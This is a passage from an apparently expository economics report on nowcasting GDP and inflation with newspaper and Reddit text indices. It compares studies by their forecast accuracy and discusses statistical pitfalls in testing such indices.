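| Past growth and news | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.373 |
| Past growth and survey | 0.341 | 0.369 | 0.371 |
| Past growth, survey and news | 0.328 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Relative RMSE from adding news to the survey model | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If forecasters can use only the survey or the news index, the survey is the better choice, especially in the first month. But adding news to the survey model reduced the RMSE by another 4% in the first month and 10% in the second and third. The 10% reductions are significant at the 10% level.

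The gain from adding news grew over the quarter because the survey-only model became less accurate, even though it had more survey data. The model with both news and the survey was slightly more accurate in the first month than later, so the growing gain doesn't mean that news became more useful. The survey-only model's extra error may be partly chance, in which case 10% overstates what news normally adds.

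None of these models includes hard data, which would be available in the third month. The 10% gain at that point therefore overstates the benefit to a forecaster who already uses industrial output.

Bortoli and colleagues also let a regression choose from about 6,000 word-based variables, much as Kalamara and colleagues did in Britain. With the survey included, this approach was less accurate than the index in all three months. They suggest the data covered too few quarters for so many variables.

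### Opening lines of Swiss articles

Burri used only titles, opening lines and short excerpts from three German-language Swiss newspapers to build 14 indicators, one for Switzerland and one for foreign countries on each of seven topics. The indicators for one topic count the words for "recession" and "crisis". The rest are tone scores based on the ten words on either side of a topic word, such as "Wirtschaft" ("economy").

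Burri smoothed the indicators over ten days and combined them into a daily index using their first principal component, the weighted average that captures as much of their shared movement as possible. Leaving out the recession counts made the nowcasts clearly worse, so such counts can be useful in a broader index even though they are close to zero in most months.

The two main benchmarks were a model that used only past GDP growth and one that used the KOF Economic Barometer, a monthly Swiss indicator that includes business surveys. The table gives relative RMSEs for the model that did best on most nowcast dates. This model predicts the news index for the rest of the quarter, as a bridge equation does, and then applies MIDAS weights.

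| Benchmark | Working days left in the quarter | All quarters | Without Covid-19 | Without Covid-19 and 2008–09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth | 39 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Past growth | 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| KOF Barometer | 39 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| KOF Barometer | 0 | 1.17 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

All the gains in the last two columns are significant at the 5% level. "Without Covid-19" leaves out only the second and third quarters of 2020. With those two quarters included, the news index was 17% less accurate than the Barometer at the end of the quarter, although the difference could be due to chance. The Barometer did better in the 2020 rebound.

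The index needed about a month of articles before it significantly beat the Barometer, a survey-based benchmark, with 38 of the quarter's 60 working days left. It predicted the following quarter's growth no better than past growth did. Barbaglia and colleagues found long-range gains, largely from separate indices for topics such as unemployment and monetary policy. Burri's single index mostly reflects current conditions, which may explain the difference.

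The choice of model also mattered. With 39 days left and Covid-19 excluded, the same index gave a relative RMSE of 0.78 with the best model, 0.81 with a bridge equation and 0.92 with an ordinary MIDAS regression. Someone who tried only the MIDAS regression might have concluded that the Swiss news index added little to the nowcast.

Burri also treated the first official GDP figure as a nowcast of the later, revised figure. Excluding the Covid-19 period, the news nowcast's RMSE was only 8% higher than the official figure's, and the nowcast was available about two months earlier. This is impressive, though it also shows how much Swiss GDP figures are revised. Over all quarters, the news nowcast's RMSE was more than twice the official figure's.

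### Early gains and unexpected shocks in the euro area

Ashwin and colleagues used translated newspaper articles to nowcast GDP growth for the euro area as a whole, and compared the results with what they call competitive and rigorous benchmarks. They found that news could materially improve the nowcasts. In an earlier version of the paper, they report that it helped especially in the first half of the quarter, when survey data were still missing.

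They also found that general-purpose measures of tone did better than economic ones after unexpected events. The general-purpose Harvard dictionary performed poorly in Shapiro and colleagues' test, but that test compared dictionaries with human ratings of ordinary economic articles. In March 2020, newspapers were full of words about illness and death, which a general dictionary is more likely to include than one written for company reports.

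A forecaster could compute one index with each type of dictionary and average the resulting nowcasts, as Barbaglia and colleagues did with their topics. A large gap between the two indices would also be a useful warning of events that the usual economic vocabulary doesn't cover.

Ashwin and colleagues also tried supervised models with non-linear effects, in which very bad news can lower the nowcast more than proportionally. These models helped to capture extreme movements in growth, but only with enough training data. They became more useful later in the sample, which suggests that they needed one crisis in the training data before they could help with another. The team has published its data and code.

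### Why the gain changes during the quarter

A simple calculation explains much of this pattern. Suppose one nowcast uses surveys and hard data and has an error variance of $V$, and another uses only news and has an error variance of $N$. If the errors are unrelated and the forecaster combines the two nowcasts with the best possible weights, the relative RMSE from adding news is

$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{V+N}}$$

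Two things change as the quarter goes on. $V$ falls as surveys and then hard data arrive, which reduces the value of news. $N$ also falls at first, because a few days of articles contain a lot of noise. Here is an invented example:

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error with surveys and hard data | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Typical error with news only | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Relative RMSE from adding news | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

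News helps most in the middle of the April to June quarter. On 3 April the forecaster would have almost no articles from the quarter to average, and by late June they would have April's industrial output and three months of surveys. Burri's index needed a month of articles, which is consistent with news helping less early in the quarter, and the results of Ashwin and colleagues are consistent with it helping less once other data are available.

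The gain in the French models didn't shrink late in the quarter, but those models had no hard data, so their $V$ never fell as it does here. If the errors of the two nowcasts are related, as they probably are when journalists report on surveys, the gains are smaller at every stage.

The same reasoning applies to how often to update an index. Daily updates are most useful in the weeks before a survey comes out. In the last month of the quarter, a forecaster with good hard data would lose little by updating the index monthly.

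### Newspapers against Reddit

Other quick sources of text, such as social media, are alternatives to news indices. *Nowcasting the euro area with social media data* (Boss, Longo and Onorante, 2025) compares newspaper tone with posts on r/europe, the largest Reddit community for European news, but for nowcasting inflation and unemployment, not GDP.

The study used keywords to select 4,825 posts about inflation and 1,934 about unemployment from 2012 to 2023. The language model Llama 3 then classified each post as a sign that inflation or unemployment would rise, a sign that it would fall, or neither. Comments counted as votes, so a post that pointed to higher inflation could be relabelled if most of the replies disagreed. About 11% of the inflation posts changed label this way.

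For newspapers, Boss and colleagues took the country indices of Barbaglia and colleagues and combined them into euro area indices. They put each daily series in a MIDAS regression with the previous month's value and compared it with a benchmark that used only that value. The relative RMSEs for 2018 to 2023 were:

| Monthly series | Best Reddit index | Best newspaper index |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.72 | 0.93 |
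| Food price inflation | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Energy price inflation | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Unemployment | 0.83 | 0.91 |

Reddit did better in every row, and also for the other four series in the study. Boss and colleagues chose the best Reddit index from 120 versions and the best newspaper index from three. They made both choices using the same months that they report results for, which favours the source with more versions. The reductions in RMSE for unemployment were not statistically significant.

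The researchers also scored the two sources differently. In a check against human labels, the language model had an F1 score of 0.71 for inflation posts, while two dictionaries scored 0.34 and 0.29. The newspaper indices use the dictionary that scored 0.29. Reddit's slang probably put the dictionaries at a disadvantage, but a language model might also have improved the newspaper indices. The fairest next test would be to score the newspaper articles with the same model and prompt.

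The time saved is also small for inflation, because the nowcasts use posts from the entire month and Eurostat publishes its flash estimate around the end of that month. Unemployment figures come out about a month later, so an early estimate is more useful for unemployment.

### What central banks use now

The ECB revised its main nowcasting models in 2025, and Eraslan and colleagues do not list newspaper text among the inputs. Dynamic factor models and vector autoregressions predict output in industry, services and construction from monthly hard data and surveys. Two bridge equations then use these predictions to estimate GDP growth.

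This is probably not because the ECB's economists are unaware of news indices. Lorena Saiz co-wrote both the description of the new models and the euro area news studies (Ashwin and colleagues; Medina Magro and Saiz). The revision also reduced the role of surveys, so an index that resembles a survey may not have been an obvious addition.

A news index would have had the best chance of improving the ECB's nowcasts for the third quarter of 2025 in the summer. From May to July, weaker surveys than expected lowered the estimates, while labour market and industrial data raised them. The largest revisions came in mid-August and mid-October, mainly because industrial output was weaker than expected. A news index might have given an earlier sign of that weakness in the summer, but by October it would have had to add information that the output figures didn't already provide.

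News can also enter a forecast through staff judgement. Since 2022, ECB and national central bank staff projections, which include judgement, have been more accurate overall than the new models. The economists who make them presumably read newspapers, so the projections may already contain some of the information in a news index. That makes them a harder benchmark than a purely statistical model.

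Elsewhere, central banks and related institutions mostly seem to publish or study news indices separately from their official nowcasts. The San Francisco Fed regularly updates its index, and Kwon and colleagues regularly update theirs on the Bank for International Settlements website. In June 2026, Beck and colleagues presented the Swiss National Bank's work at a Bank of England event. They described surveys and nowcasts as the tools central banks rely on for real-time assessment.

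A central bank could start by running a news model alongside its main one. The ECB already uses a machine learning model, a quantile regression forest, as a similar cross-check. A separate news model would be easy to drop if it failed, and its record of real-time nowcasts would be better evidence than any test on past data.

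## Whether a country's own index beats a general news index

To nowcast Austrian GDP, a forecaster can use an index built from news about Austria or one built from all the news in a corpus. The Austrian index can reflect events that affect only Austria, such as the failure of an Austrian bank. The general index misses most of these events, but it uses far more text, so it is less noisy. The better choice depends on how much local events affect Austrian growth and how much journalists write about Austria.

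### Local information and noise

Suppose a country's growth is the sum of two unrelated parts, one shared with its neighbours and one local. The shared part has a variance of 1 and the local part has a variance of 0.5, so growth has a variance of 1.5. The general index equals the shared part plus noise with a variance of 0.1. The country index equals the country's growth plus noise with a variance of $v$.

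A forecaster who knows these variances can give each index the weight that minimises the expected squared error. With the general index alone, the remaining error variance is

$$1.5-\frac{1^2}{1+0.1}\approx 0.59$$

Most of this is the local part, which general news cannot predict however much of it there is. With the country index alone, the error variance is

$$1.5-\frac{1.5^2}{1.5+v}=\frac{1.5\,v}{1.5+v}$$

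The two indices tie when $v$ is about 0.98. On either side of that value, the results look like this:

| Noise in the country index ($v$) | General index alone | Country index alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.375 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.857 | 0.46 |

A country index can be worth building even if it performs worse than a general index. In the second row the country index is clearly worse, but adding it to the general index reduces the error variance by 23%, because only the country index contains information about the local part. The best weights are then 0.70 for the general index and 0.23 for the country index. With the less noisy country index, they are 0.42 and 0.54.

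More text would also help. If the noise in different sentences is unrelated, doubling the number of sentences would cut $v$ from 2 to 1 and almost close the gap between the two indices.

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the weights. If growth and the predictors are normally distributed, an ordinary regression with $p$ predictors and $T$ quarters of data multiplies the expected squared error by

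$$\left(1+\frac{1}{T}\right)\frac{T-2}{T-p-2}$$

With 40 quarters, the factor is 1.05 for one predictor, 1.08 for two and 1.39 for ten. In the second row of the table, using both indices gives an error of 0.49, well below the 0.62 from the general index alone. If the forecaster instead splits the country's news into nine series, one for each of three topics in each of three months, there are ten predictors including the general index. If the nine series together contain no more information than the country's single index, the error rises to 0.63, slightly worse than using the general index alone.

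The choice of index matters much less for a group of countries. With 19 countries of equal size, the local parts mostly cancel out in the group's total, and their variance falls from 0.5 to about 0.03. The general index leaves an error variance of 0.12. The average of 19 noisy country indices, each with a $v$ of 2, leaves 0.10, because averaging removes most of the noise as well. A test on euro area GDP is therefore very weak evidence about which index is better for Austria.

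### Nineteen country indices in the euro area

Babii and colleagues call it a "presumption" that country-specific indices measure local conditions more precisely than a general one. They built such indices for 19 countries, but their main question was whether it is better to nowcast euro area GDP directly or to nowcast each country's GDP and combine the results.

The indices rely on three international sources instead of local newspapers. These sources publish little about small countries, so $v$ is likely to be large for those countries.

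Each country has six news series, one for tone and one for volume on each of three topics: the economy, employment and inflation. The models also use 64 standard series, of which 57 are monthly. Of the monthly series, 47 exist for individual countries. The test uses real-time vintages of the data and covers the 28 quarters from 2016 to 2022. The models nowcast each quarter two months before it ends, one month before, and at its end.

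The benchmark model predicts euro area growth from data for the whole area. Most of its competitors first produce a nowcast for every country. They do this in one of three ways:

- a pooled panel, which is one regression for all the countries, so that a given change in Belgian news has the same effect on the Belgian nowcast as an equal change in German news has on the German one
- a panel in which only the effect of past GDP growth differs between countries
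- a separate regression for each country

The table gives RMSEs relative to the benchmark's. The last row is for a model that predicts euro area growth directly from all the countries' data.

| Model | 2016–2022: 2 months before | 1 month before | End of quarter | 2016–2019: 2 months before | 1 month before | End of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled panel, 19 countries | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 1.64 | 1.88 | 2.17 |
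| Panel with own effects of past growth | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1.68 | 1.58 | 1.84 |
| Separate regressions, 19 countries | 0.80 | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Pooled panel, four largest countries | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| Separate regressions, four largest countries | 0.81 | 1.05 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| One regression with every country's data | 1.50 | 2.14 | 1.69 | 1.65 | 1.05 | 0.75 |

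Over the whole period, which the pandemic quarters dominate, the pooled panel's RMSE was 28% to 34% lower than the benchmark's. Before the pandemic, the panel was much less accurate than the benchmark. Its typical error at the end of the quarter was then about 0.38 percentage points, compared with 0.18 for the benchmark and 0.13 for the separate regressions.

This reversal fits the example above. In 2020 all the countries' economies collapsed and recovered together, so the common part of growth was much larger than the local parts, and one set of coefficients worked for all of them. In ordinary quarters the differences between countries mattered more. But the models in the table differ in their coefficients and in how they combine the data, so comparing them does not show whether a country's own news is better than general news.

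#### Do the small countries matter?

In the paper subtitled "Why small Euro area countries matter", adding the 15 smaller countries to the four largest reduced the RMSE of the separate regressions by 2% to 9% before the pandemic. Adding them cut the pooled panel's RMSE by 5% to 18% over the whole period, but roughly doubled it or more in 2016–2019.

Babii and colleagues give several reasons why including small countries might help. A panel with more countries allows more precise estimates of the coefficients. Belgium publishes good survey data early. Belgian economic news may also be a useful signal for Germany and France, because the three economies are closely linked. Only the last reason concerns newspapers, and it is hard to judge because the word list counts mentions of "Brussels" as news about Belgium.

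The weights in the sum also affect the results. Babii and colleagues tried four sets. The two that did best in the separate regressions were each country's share of euro area GDP and the weights that best reproduce euro area growth from the countries' growth rates. The table above uses the latter. The other two sets depend on the absolute size of each country's growth, either in the last quarter or over all past quarters.

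Before the pandemic, the version based on the last quarter had an RMSE up to six times the benchmark's in the separate regressions. Ireland may be one reason. If Irish GDP grew by 10% in a quarter and GDP in each of the other 18 countries grew by 0.5%, Ireland would get 53% of the weight in the next euro area nowcast.

In the weights that best reproduce euro area growth, the small countries' total weight rose after 2020 from about 0.3 to about 0.6 times that of the four largest countries. Babii and colleagues take this as evidence that information from small countries became important. But the weights depend on GDP figures, not on how well each country's news or other data predicted those figures. During the pandemic, growth rates also moved so closely together that many different sets of weights would have reproduced euro area growth almost equally well.

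#### Results for individual countries

The appendix compares the pooled panel with the separate regressions for each country's own GDP. A value below 1 in this table means that the pooled panel had the lower RMSE in 2016–2019:

| Country | 2 months before | 1 month before | End of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 1.90 | 1.73 | 2.03 |
| France | 1.54 | 3.13 | 2.50 |
| Germany | 0.84 | 1.36 | 1.33 |
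| Italy | 1.78 | 1.85 | 1.92 |
| Spain | 1.64 | 3.77 | 2.06 |
| Ireland | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lithuania | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Slovenia | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

Across all 19 countries and three dates, the pooled panel did better in 24 of 57 comparisons before the pandemic and in 43 of 57 over the whole period. Before the pandemic, it did better on all three dates only for Ireland, Lithuania and Slovenia, and it did worse on all three for France, Italy and Spain.

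This is roughly what one would expect if small countries have noisier data, since sharing coefficients with other countries helps most when a country's own data are a poor guide. But size isn't the whole explanation, because the panel also did better for Portugal than for Malta. Both models use each country's own news index, so the table is evidence for sharing coefficients with other countries, not for replacing a country's own news with general news.

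#### How much the news added

Babii and colleagues tested the value of news by removing it. For this they averaged three models, namely the pooled panel and the separate regressions for 19 countries, and a panel for the four largest. They computed the combination with and without the news series:

| RMSE relative to the benchmark | 2016–2022: 2 months before | 1 month before | End of quarter | 2016–2019: 2 months before | 1 month before | End of quarter |
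|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With news | 0.693 | 0.815 | 0.717 | 0.831 | 0.770 | 0.733 |
| Without news | 0.701 | 0.832 | 0.725 | 0.890 | 0.801 | 0.773 |
| Reduction from adding news | 1% | 2% | 1% | 7% | 4% | 5% |

They describe the gains as marginal, at 1% to 5%, though their figures imply gains of up to 7%. Before the pandemic, the benchmark's RMSE was only about 0.2 percentage points, so reducing the error from 0.890 to 0.831 times the benchmark's is an improvement of about 0.01 points. Their significance tests compare the two combinations with the benchmark, not with each other, so the tests do not establish that news contributed more than chance.

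The choice of model matters about as much. A vector autoregression with seven conventional series for each country and no newspaper data had relative RMSEs of 0.85, 0.79 and 0.85 in 2016–2019. At the first two dates, its RMSE was within 3% of that of the combination with news.

The variables that the pooled panel selected give the indices stronger support. A chart of them shows that the panel often selected news series, especially those about inflation, though rarely those about employment. It never selected exchange rates or share prices, which are also available daily. But a panel could select a country's inflation index because of its common part, its local part or both.

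None of these models replaces the country indices with a general index, so the comparison shows only what 19 country indices add to a model with no news. A single euro area index might have given the same 1% to 7% improvement, or more, so the study does not test the presumption that a country's own index does better.

### What the theory covers

Babii and colleagues also derive limits on the size of the forecast errors. Let $N$ be the number of countries, $T$ the number of quarters and $s$ the number of predictors that matter, which for simplicity is the same in every country. Leaving out the logarithms, the terms are:

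| Method | Error from estimating the coefficients | Bias if coefficients differ between countries |
|---|---|---|
| One regression on euro area averages | $s^2/(NT)$ | Yes |
| One regression on every country's data | $s^2/T$ | No |
| Separate regressions, then a weighted sum | $s^2/T$ | No |
| Pooled panel, then a weighted sum | $s^2/(N^2T)$ | Yes |

All four methods also have an unavoidable error of order $1/N$. With 19 countries, the estimation term for the pooled panel is 19 times smaller than for the regression on euro area averages and 361 times smaller than for the separate regressions. These ratios come from the rates at which errors shrink as data accumulate, so they do not give the size of the difference in any actual sample.

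The pooled panel benefits from using $N\times T$ observations to estimate one set of coefficients, but that set is inaccurate when the right coefficients differ between countries. For example, if news has an effect of 0.1 in one country and 0.3 in another, a shared coefficient of 0.2 is wrong for both.

Babii and colleagues conclude that the pooled panel is always better than the regression on euro area averages. (A later summary in the paper ranks the methods the other way round, but its inequality signs seem to be reversed.) This is right for the estimation error, but the bias can favour the regression on averages. Its coefficients minimise the error for the euro area itself, while those of the pooled panel minimise the errors for individual countries, so with enough data the regression on averages cannot do worse on average for euro area growth.

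In simulations, the regression on euro area averages had a mean squared error at least 15% higher than the pooled panel's in every case, even with large differences between countries. But in the actual nowcasts for 2016–2019, the pooled panel did much worse than the model for the whole area. Two plausible reasons are large differences between the countries' coefficients and the small number of quarters.

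The theory is even less informative about general news. Babii and colleagues assume that each country's data are independent of the other countries' data. In the example with a common and a local part, this would mean there is no common part, so a general index would be almost useless for any single country by assumption. The theorems help with the choice between pooled and separate regressions, but they leave out the shared movements that would make a general index useful.

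### How similar the news is across countries

Building a separate index for each country makes sense only if the indices move differently. Barbaglia and colleagues compared the quarterly tone of news in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. The correlations between countries ranged from −0.08, for news about unemployment in Germany and Italy, to 0.68, for news about inflation in Italy and Spain.

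Inflation and monetary policy news moved together within the euro area, as one would expect of countries that share a central bank. Tone about the financial sector was also fairly similar, while tone about manufacturing differed more. Tone about the economy as a whole moved together in France, Italy and Spain, and more independently in Germany and the United Kingdom.

Even the highest of these correlations means that two indices share only 46% of their variance (0.68²). It is tempting to attribute the rest to local economic conditions, but noise would have the same effect. In the invented example, two country indices have a correlation of

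$$\frac{1}{1+0.5+v}$$

The correlation is 0.5 when $v$ is 0.5, but it would also be 0.5 if growth had no local part and $v$ were 1. The country index beats the general one in the first case, but in the second it has ten times as much noise and no extra information about growth.

An index builder can distinguish the two cases by splitting each country's newspapers into halves, as in a reliability check. Halving the text doubles the noise. In the first case, two halves of the Italian press would correlate at 0.6 with each other, and each would correlate at 0.4 with half of the Spanish press. In the second case, both correlations would be 0.33. A higher correlation within countries than between them therefore suggests local content. It doesn't prove that the content is about growth, because Italian newspapers also share Italian politics and agency stories.

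#### Different topics in different countries

Barbaglia and colleagues also found that different topics helped to predict GDP in different countries. In their out-of-sample nowcasts, these indices beat the benchmark at the 5% level:

| Country | Topics |
|---|---|
| France | Inflation, unemployment |
| Germany | None |
| Italy | None |
| Spain | Economy, financial sector, monetary policy |
| United Kingdom | Economy, financial sector, manufacturing |

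One suggested explanation for the differences between countries is that public attention varies. News about inflation may matter more in Germany, for example, because Germans worry more about inflation. That explanation came from regressions over the whole period, and it doesn't match the nowcasts very well, since inflation news significantly improved nowcasts in France but not in Germany. With six topics and only 52 quarters, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

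Real differences of this kind would be a reason to give each country its own coefficients, but not necessarily its own index. If financial news matters more in Britain than in Italy, a forecaster could use the same general financial index for both countries, with a larger coefficient for Britain.

#### Country data and euro area data

Older research on conventional data offers some support for working country by country. Babii and colleagues report that Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2003) got better forecasts of EU inflation and GDP by forecasting each country and adding up the results than by forecasting the totals directly.

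This suggests that national data contain information that is lost in the totals. But statistical offices measure output with similar methods in large and small countries, while newspapers write much less about small ones. The result may therefore hold for industrial output but not for news, particularly in countries like Malta and Estonia.

### Local and global news in share prices

The clearest comparisons of local and global news concern share prices. *Media Sentiment and International Asset Prices* (Fraiberger, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses 4 million Reuters articles from 1991 to 2015 about 25 countries. It scores tone by counting positive and negative words, and builds two kinds of daily index. A country's local index leaves out any article that mentions another country. The global index measures the tone of news from around the world.

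They then estimated how share prices respond when each index rises by one standard deviation:

| Index | Largest rise in share prices | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Local | About 0.05% | Disappears after a week |
| Global | 0.25% | Takes 10 to 15 days to build up and lasts at least three weeks |

The rise was about 0.10% with an ordinary country index, which includes articles that also mention other countries. Removing those articles cut the effect roughly in half, so part of the apparent effect of a country's own news comes from news it shares with other countries.

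Noise might explain some of the difference between the local and global indices. Reuters published about 20 articles a day on each country other than the United States, so the local indices are based on much less text. If only a share $R$ of an index's variance is signal, the measured effect of a one-standard-deviation rise is multiplied by $\sqrt{R}$. Noise alone would reduce an effect of 0.25% to 0.05% only if $R$ were 4%, which seems too low for 20 articles a day.

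Freire, Moin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Global News Networks and Return Predictability*, using more than 520 million articles from 14 developed countries in the GDELT database. They measure how each country's media report on every other country, and find that global sentiment contains information about share prices that local sentiment does not.

These results shouldn't be applied directly to GDP. Fraiberger and colleagues found that the global index affected prices mainly through foreign investors, who can quickly sell shares in many countries. Factories and shops don't respond that quickly. Surprises in economic data from the major economies explained only 20% of the variation in global tone, and Fraiberger and colleagues attribute most of the rest to investors' mood.

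This is a reason for nowcasters to be cautious about general indices. The noise variance of 0.1 in the invented example assumes that a general index measures the common part of growth almost perfectly. If most of its movements reflect investors' mood, its effective noise is much higher, and averaging more articles will not reduce it because the mood affects all of them. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 0.1, the general index's error variance would be 1.0. A country index would then be better even with a $v$ of 2, as long as the same mood did not affect it too.

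### Comparisons that use output

No published study seems to have nowcast a country's GDP with both its own newspaper index and a general news index while keeping everything else the same. A few come close in some respects.

Fraiberger (2016), in *News Sentiment and Cross-Country Fluctuations*, built tone indices for 12 countries from Reuters articles and added them to regressions of GDP growth on its own past values. The RMSE fell by 9.1% on average. However, Fraiberger measured this error on the same data used to estimate the regressions, where extra predictors almost always reduce it, even if they are useless. Fraiberger also didn't compare the country indices with a global index.

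The results suggest that more articles don't guarantee a better index. The corpus ranged from 10,106 articles about Sweden to 86,182 about the United Kingdom, yet positive and negative tone together significantly predicted Swedish growth but not British growth. The two countries also differ in other ways, however.

#### Own and foreign uncertainty indices

Junttila and Vataja (2018), in *Economic Policy Uncertainty Effects for Forecasting Future Real Economic Activity*, come closest to a direct test. They forecast industrial output in the euro area and the United Kingdom using policy uncertainty indices for Europe, the United Kingdom and the United States. They entered each index separately into the same regression, so only the source of the uncertainty changed.

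They used monthly data for 1997 to 2016, estimated each regression on the previous five years and split the results at the collapse of Lehman Brothers in September 2008. The indices gave different answers in the two places:

- **Euro area:** Before the crisis, the model that added only the European index to past output had the best forecasts. From the crisis on, models with only an uncertainty index had the worst, and financial data such as share prices did better.
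- **United Kingdom:** American uncertainty had the strongest link with British output before the crisis, and the role of European uncertainty grew afterwards. The British index was not the strongest in either period.

The area's own index did best in one case and a foreign index in the other. News about main trading partners can be expected to matter for a small open economy, or even a medium-sized one like the United Kingdom. The three indices were also highly correlated, so a few months of data could change their ranking. At a horizon of 24 months, the ranking changed again, with British uncertainty most useful for the euro area after the crisis and European uncertainty most useful for the United Kingdom before it.

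This does not directly test GDP nowcasts, because the main forecasts are for 12 months ahead and this version of the uncertainty indices is not based only on newspapers. An American index is also not a general news index, although it may work rather like one because American news has so much influence elsewhere.

#### State news and national news

A similar choice arises within the United States, where *(Almost) 200 Years of News-Based Economic Sentiment* uses 200 million pages from 13,000 local newspapers to measure economic sentiment for the whole country and for each state over 170 years. The measure predicts national and local GDP growth, even when the regression includes common predictors.

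This shows that local newspapers contain information about local growth. But a state's economy moves with the national economy, so national news would also predict the state's growth to some extent. A local index is needed only if it improves predictions from a regression that already includes the national index. The study also found that coverage has become more negative in every state over the past half-century. This shared trend probably doesn't come from local economic conditions, and it could make local indices look more alike than the local economies are.

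#### Comparisons of two country indices

Studies that compare two indices for the same country don't show whether a country's own index beats a general news index. For example, *The Language of Uncertainty* (Kilic and Balli, 2025) reports stronger and longer-lasting economic effects with an uncertainty index from Turkish-language newspapers than with one from English-language newspapers. But both indices are about Turkey, and the Turkish-language one uses 315 keywords instead of eight.

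Other studies choose one kind of news from the start. Barbaglia and colleagues excluded foreign news from their American indices because they wanted to forecast the American economy. This could remove useful information, such as news of a recession in a country that buys many American exports. Burri's Swiss index, by contrast, combines domestic and foreign indicators, which is sensible for a small economy that trades a lot.

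### How to test it

Anyone with a corpus that covers several countries could make the missing comparison quite cheaply, because the articles and their scores already exist. For each country, the builder would run the same nowcasting model five times:

1. without news
2. with a general index that uses every scored sentence, whatever country it is about
3. with the country's own index
4. with both indices
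5. with the index of another country that has a similar number of sentences

Comparing the second and third runs shows which index is better, and the fourth run shows whether a forecaster should choose between them at all. All the indices need the same topics, smoothing and number of monthly values. Otherwise, the version with more series could do worse only because it has more coefficients to estimate.

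The fifth run checks what the country index contains. If Portuguese news improves nowcasts of Austrian GDP as much as Austrian news does, the Austrian index is probably useful because of what it has in common with other countries' news, and a general index would measure that common part with less noise.

For large countries, the general index needs a second version that leaves out the country's own news. If 40% of the sentences in a euro area corpus were about Germany, for example, the general index would be largely a German index. Finding that it performed as well as Germany's own index would then be little evidence of whether news from elsewhere is useful.

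The builder should compare the nowcasts with each country's own GDP, because local differences mostly cancel out in the euro area total. Plotting each country's result against its number of sentences would also be useful. If the example at the start of this section is realistic, the country index should do best in countries like Germany and France, and the general index in countries like Malta and Estonia. The two should do equally well at some number of sentences in between, which the builder of a new index could use to judge whether a country has enough news of its own.

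## How forecast tests of news indices mislead

A weak test can make even a useless index seem to improve nowcasts. Most faults in forecast tests make news look more helpful than it is, but a few make it look less helpful.

### Too few quarters

Forecasts of quarterly GDP can be tested against only four results a year. Barbaglia and colleagues tested their European indices on 52 quarters, and Babii and colleagues had only 16 quarters from before the pandemic. Over so few quarters, luck alone can produce accuracy gains as large as many that studies report.

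Suppose a forecaster adds a useless index to a model, so that the versions with and without it are equally accurate in the long run. If their errors are normally distributed and have a correlation of $\rho$, the relative RMSE over $n$ quarters will typically differ from 1 by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{n}}$$

| Quarters | Typical chance difference, $\rho=0.9$ | Typical chance difference, $\rho=0.98$ |
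|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11% | 5% |
| 28 | 8% | 4% |
| 52 | 6% | 3% |
| 100 | 4% | 2% |

Before the pandemic, adding news cut the RMSE of Babii and colleagues' combined nowcasts by 4% to 7%. In a sample of only 16 quarters, a useless index could easily do the same by chance.

Selective publication makes this worse. With 52 quarters and a correlation of 0.9, a gain has to reach about 10% to be significant at the 5% level. If the true gain is 4%, every significant estimate is at least about 2.5 times the true gain, and studies that find no significant gain may never be published.

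Forecasting each quarter several times adds little information. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, used language models to score Federal Reserve statements and minutes, then added the scores to nowcasts of US GDP. They made 150 nowcasts of only 50 quarters. The smallest difference in RMSE that their test had an 80% chance of detecting was between 8.8% and 13.1%, depending on the models compared.

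Researchers should report this minimum next to their results. They can also test the index on monthly series such as industrial output, which provide three times as many results as quarterly series. Barbaglia and colleagues acknowledge that their samples are short, and suggest relying on regressions fitted to the whole period if the test period was unusual. These regressions use more data, but a significant coefficient in one does not guarantee smaller errors in new quarters.

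### The pandemic outweighs everything else

Two months before the end of the quarter, Babii and colleagues' benchmark had an RMSE of 0.185 percentage points in the 16 quarters up to 2019. Over all 28 quarters up to 2022, its RMSE was 4.960. Squaring each RMSE and multiplying by the number of quarters gives the total squared error:

$$16\times0.185^2\approx0.55\qquad\qquad 28\times4.960^2\approx688.8$$

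The last 12 of the 28 quarters therefore account for 99.92% of the total, and for at least 99.8% when the nowcasts are made later in the quarter.

Over the whole period, the pooled panel had a relative RMSE of 0.661 at this date, even though its RMSE in the first 16 quarters, before the pandemic, was 64% higher than the benchmark's. Perfect nowcasts for those 16 quarters would have lowered the figure only to 0.659, so performance in ordinary quarters has almost no effect on a result like this.

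Studies should report results for both the pre-pandemic years and the pandemic, because the earlier years alone don't show how the model performs in a crisis, when a central bank most needs a good nowcast. Repeating the test with one year left out at a time shows whether a gain depends on a single episode.

Arunkumar and colleagues compared eight language models that could have seen later events with models trained only on earlier text. They had already excluded the second and third quarters of 2020. When they also excluded the rest of 2020, all eight gave nowcasts at least as accurate as those from the models trained on earlier text, with gains of up to 7.7%. When they excluded 2021, all eight did worse, by up to 5.1%.

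### Gains that come only in recessions

A single relative RMSE can also hide the fact that news helped for two years and did nothing for the other eleven. The fluctuation test, which Giacomini and Rossi introduced in 2010, checks for this by comparing two models over a moving window:

$$F_t=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt m}\sum_{j=t-m/2}^{t+m/2-1}\left(e_{0,j}^2-e_{1,j}^2\right)$$

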